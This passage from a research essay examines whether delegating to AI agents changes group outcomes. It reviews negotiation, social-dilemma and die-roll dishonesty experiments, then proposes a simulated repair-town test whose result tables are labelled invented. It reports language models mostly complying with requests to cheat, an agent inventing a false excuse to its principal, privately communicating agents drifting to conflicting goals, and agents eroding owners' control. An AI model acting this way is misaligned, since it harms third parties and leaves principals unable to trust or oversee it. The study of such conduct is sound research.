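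After 216 people had played, the researchers replayed every game with AI agents that had the same chips and values. GPT-4o's groups gained about as much in total as the human groups, so a test that compared only the totals would not have shown that they traded differently. People favoured one-for-one swaps, while the language models sometimes offered as many as five chips for one.

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) let 243 people playing a later version of the game hand over some of their turns to an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Groups without AI had achieved about 54 percent of the best possible gain, and groups with access to the agent achieved about 62 percent. The difference was significant on its own (p = 0.034), but not after a correction for testing three kinds of assistance (p = 0.10). Roughly half of the benefit went to players who weren't using the agent,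 because they received better offers from those who were. If the effect is real, access to the agent improved the collective result without any change in what people wanted.

### People acting through machines

Social dilemmas, in which selfish choices hurt the group, are closer to the cases that worry both camps. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, found that people programmed self-driving cars to cooperate more than they would have if driving themselves. The researchers' explanation is that people pay less attention to the selfish short-term reward when they program in advance. The experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). The effect did not depend on the volunteers' social values,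 as Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports, and it persisted when they could reprogram their cars during the game.

This is evidence that acting through a machine can change an outcome even if the people have the same values. It is only weak support for the autonomy view, though, because the change was toward what the group as a whole would prefer.

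*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) studied a game that resembles the problem of preventing a disaster. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, they all have a 90 percent chance of losing everything. If all six give 2 units every round, they reach the target exactly and each keep 20.

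Eight of 12 groups succeeded when people played for themselves. When people chose a ready-made program to play for them, 13 of 15 groups succeeded, and when they adjusted a program, 7 of 8 did. These samples are so small that a few groups could have changed the pattern. The researchers suggest that a program can help people stick to a plan, because they can't abandon it when they are tempted or angry at someone who gives too little. If so, faithful agents might supply some of the commitment that people in a prisoner's dilemma lack.

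A larger follow-up, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), had less encouraging results. In it, 460 people played in groups of four, with a target of 80 coins and a 50 percent risk of loss. When players could give 0, 2 or 4 coins, groups that delegated contributed more than groups that didn't, averaging almost 92 coins. After the players who delegated saw the result and reprogrammed their agents for a second game, their groups' average fell to just under 80. When players could also give 1 or 3 coins, 91 percent of the groups playing for themselves reached the target, and groups that delegated did significantly worse. Players who delegated had to program their agents in advance, so they couldn't adjust during the game as the others could.

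Delegation can also change what people ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. Nobody else could see the rolls. About 95 percent of the people who reported their own rolls were honest, compared with about 75 percent of those who gave a machine an explicit rule for each number and about 50 percent of those who chose example data for it to learn from. Other participants set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15 percent chose full accuracy.

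Money was presumably worth the same to people in every group, but the dial let them cheat without spelling out a lie. Researchers who change the machine while trying to hold wants constant may therefore change which wants people are willing to act on. The conflict view can explain this if it counts the wish to feel honest as a want, but its defenders must then accept that the design of a control panel helps determine which want people act on.

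In another part of the study, principals wrote their instructions in ordinary language, and both people and language models carried them out. When the instructions asked for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, even though complying would have earned them more. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly complied. Replacing reluctant employees with obedient agents could therefore make a whole market less honest even if the principals' requests did not change. The dishonesty would come from principals who wanted to cheat, as the conflict view holds, but also from the loss of employees who would have refused.

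### Why imperfect agents confuse the results

In all these experiments, a surprising collective result may come from the agents' interaction, but it may also arise because principals gave poor instructions, or because agents misunderstood the instructions or weren't really trying to follow them. The two views disagree only about faithful agents, and no study so far has shown that its agents were fully faithful.

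Großmann points out that several recent studies of groups of agents did not establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand, so the new conditions in these studies may only have exposed flaws that were already there. In one study, by Nakamura and colleagues, agents with a shared goal began to pursue conflicting ones once they could communicate privately. In another, Bajaj and colleagues substantially changed a group's decisions by changing the order in which the agents interacted, while keeping the models and prompts the same.

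The experiments with human principals have the same problem. The excess contributions in Terrucha and colleagues' first game disappeared once people had corrected their programs, but before that they could have been mistaken for a new generosity caused by delegating. In Anthropic's market, an agent arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog apologised for a late reply, saying it had been busy moving house. The agent had invented this excuse, which did no harm, but the principal hadn't asked for it.

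Small lapses also add up. If 50 agents each make one decision and each has a 1 percent chance of failing its principal, the chance that at least one fails is about 40 percent. In a competitive market, others may copy a profitable lapse.

Researchers have begun to measure agents more carefully before drawing conclusions about groups. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) gives agents a fixed goal and compares them with ideal negotiators in the same position. The comparison shows whether an agent created value, handed it to the other side, or destroyed it by stalling or by accepting a deal worse than no deal. This tests competence, so an agent could fail while trying its best.

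*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) comes closer to measuring faithfulness. It gives each agent a written mandate that sets the worst deal the agent may accept. The mandate may also list documents the agent can share only with the principal's consent and a sensitive fact it must never mention. The agent then negotiates with a counterpart such as an insurer or a roommate. The researchers know the best outcome a faithful agent could reach, but the agent doesn't. The agent's initial prompt is the same whichever of seven tactics the other side uses, so any systematic difference in its conduct comes from the pressure it meets in the negotiation.

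An agent could still pass a test with one counterpart and behave differently among hundreds. Researchers could deal with this without perfect agents by running the same market with agents of several known levels of faithfulness. If the bad outcome shrinks steadily toward zero as the agents become more faithful, poor delegation is probably the cause. If it stays about the same size, the interaction among the agents is the more likely cause.

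### An experiment with screened agents

One test would use a simulated town with ten repair businesses, each owned by a participant and run by an AI agent. Jobs arrive steadily, and the software gives each one to the first agent to claim it. There are no customers, so a customer preference for speed could not explain the result. An agent can ask its owner before deciding on a job's price and materials, but asking takes time and loses other jobs. The test would measure the share of decisions that owners still control, meaning that they saw the details and could have said no. That share starts at 90 percent.

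The researchers set what the owners want by choosing what to pay them for. *Profit owners* earn money only from their own business's jobs. *Control owners* earn money only for keeping owners in control across the whole town, so they have no reason to let their agents stop asking.

*Torn owners* earn money from jobs, but each of them loses 50 cents for every business that stops asking. An owner whose business is the only one to stop gains $2 from extra jobs and ends up $1.50 better off. If all ten stop, no business is faster than the others, the extra jobs disappear, and each owner loses $5. Torn owners are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, while control owners have no conflict with each other and no temptation to stop asking.

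In half of the towns, owners can adopt a pact that requires every agent to ask, and they can amend it by majority vote. The software enforces the pact. The agents write their own working practices in ordinary language, so they can obey the pact's wording and still save time in many ways, such as packing fifty decisions into one question.

After each round, two businesses close and reopen with the same owner, agent and mandate, but with working practices copied from another business. In half of the towns, the least busy businesses close and copy the busiest. In the rest, the software randomly picks which businesses close and which they copy. An agent may change the copied practices whenever it thinks its owner would want that. Each business can handle only a limited number of jobs, so a fast business's practices can't become dominant in the town unless other businesses copy them.

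Three kinds of owner, a pact or no pact, and two rules for copying make 12 combinations. Ten towns per combination would require 1,200 participants, about as many as de Melo and colleagues had.

Before the market opens, each agent makes 300 decisions alone, and the researchers fix the best answer to each in advance. An agent that would fail its owner on 1 percent of decisions has about a 5 percent chance of getting through all 300 without a mistake. The researchers write the mandates themselves so that the owners' fluency with machines doesn't affect the results. They test the agents again at the end, and run extra towns with agents they know to be worse.

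The agents also predict the outcome beforehand and advise their owners. After 30 of the 40 rounds, the researchers make every business ask its owner again and see whether the practice lasts. At the end, they show the owners how the outcome came about and ask how much they would pay to undo it. The experiment therefore covers all six tests.

If the conflict view is right, the share of decisions that owners control at the end might look like this. All the numbers are invented:

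| Owners | No pact, copying the busiest | No pact, copying by lot | Pact, copying the busiest | Pact, copying by lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Profit** | 10% | 12% | 11% | 12% |
| **Torn** | 20% | 22% | 90% | 91% |
| **Control** | 92% | 93% | 93% | 94% |

What owners want matters most, and the copying rule hardly matters. Profit owners have no use for a pact. Torn owners keep control only with a pact, so their loss of control without one is a coordination failure. Their agents should also have predicted the loss and recommended the pact.

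If the autonomy view is right, the invented results might instead be:

| Owners | No pact, copying the busiest | No pact, copying by lot | Pact, copying the busiest | Pact, copying by lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Profit** | 8% | 12% | 9% | 12% |
| **Torn** | 9% | 22% | 22% | 90% |
| **Control** | 15% | 92% | 25% | 93% |

Control owners who copy the busiest businesses can help tell the two views apart. They all want control and have nothing to gain by giving it up, yet they lose it, and a pact that they all support hardly helps. After the researchers restore control in round 30, the owners lose it again, perhaps in a different way. This loss does not occur when the software picks businesses at random.

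The towns that copy by lot also guard against the confound. If owners lost control in those towns too, the result would support neither view, because those towns have no conflicting wants and no selection. The most likely explanation would be that the agents were less faithful than the screening suggested, or that they all made the same mistake. Running the experiment with several different models would help distinguish between these two possibilities.

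Even well-screened agents will make occasional mistakes, such as wrongly thinking that a bundle of fifty questions leaves the owner in control. The experiment measures whether selection multiplies these mistakes faster than agents and owners correct them. Suppose copying makes decisions outside the owners' control grow by a quarter each round relative to the others, and agents and owners then correct a fraction *r* of them. The share of decisions outside the owners' control settles at 1 − 5*r*, or at zero if *r* is a fifth or more. That share is half if they correct 10 percent each round, and 85 percent if they correct 3 percent.

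Each view might then be right about different markets, depending on how fast people and their agents correct mistakes. A defender of the conflict view could also object that the researchers imposed the rule that rewards speed, whereas in a real economy somebody keeps such a rule in place because it suits them. Letting the owners in some of the towns vote on that rule would show how much this matters. To learn how quickly lapses spread in a real industry, researchers would still have to measure how fast businesses that skip human checks gain customers, and how often other businesses bring the checks back.
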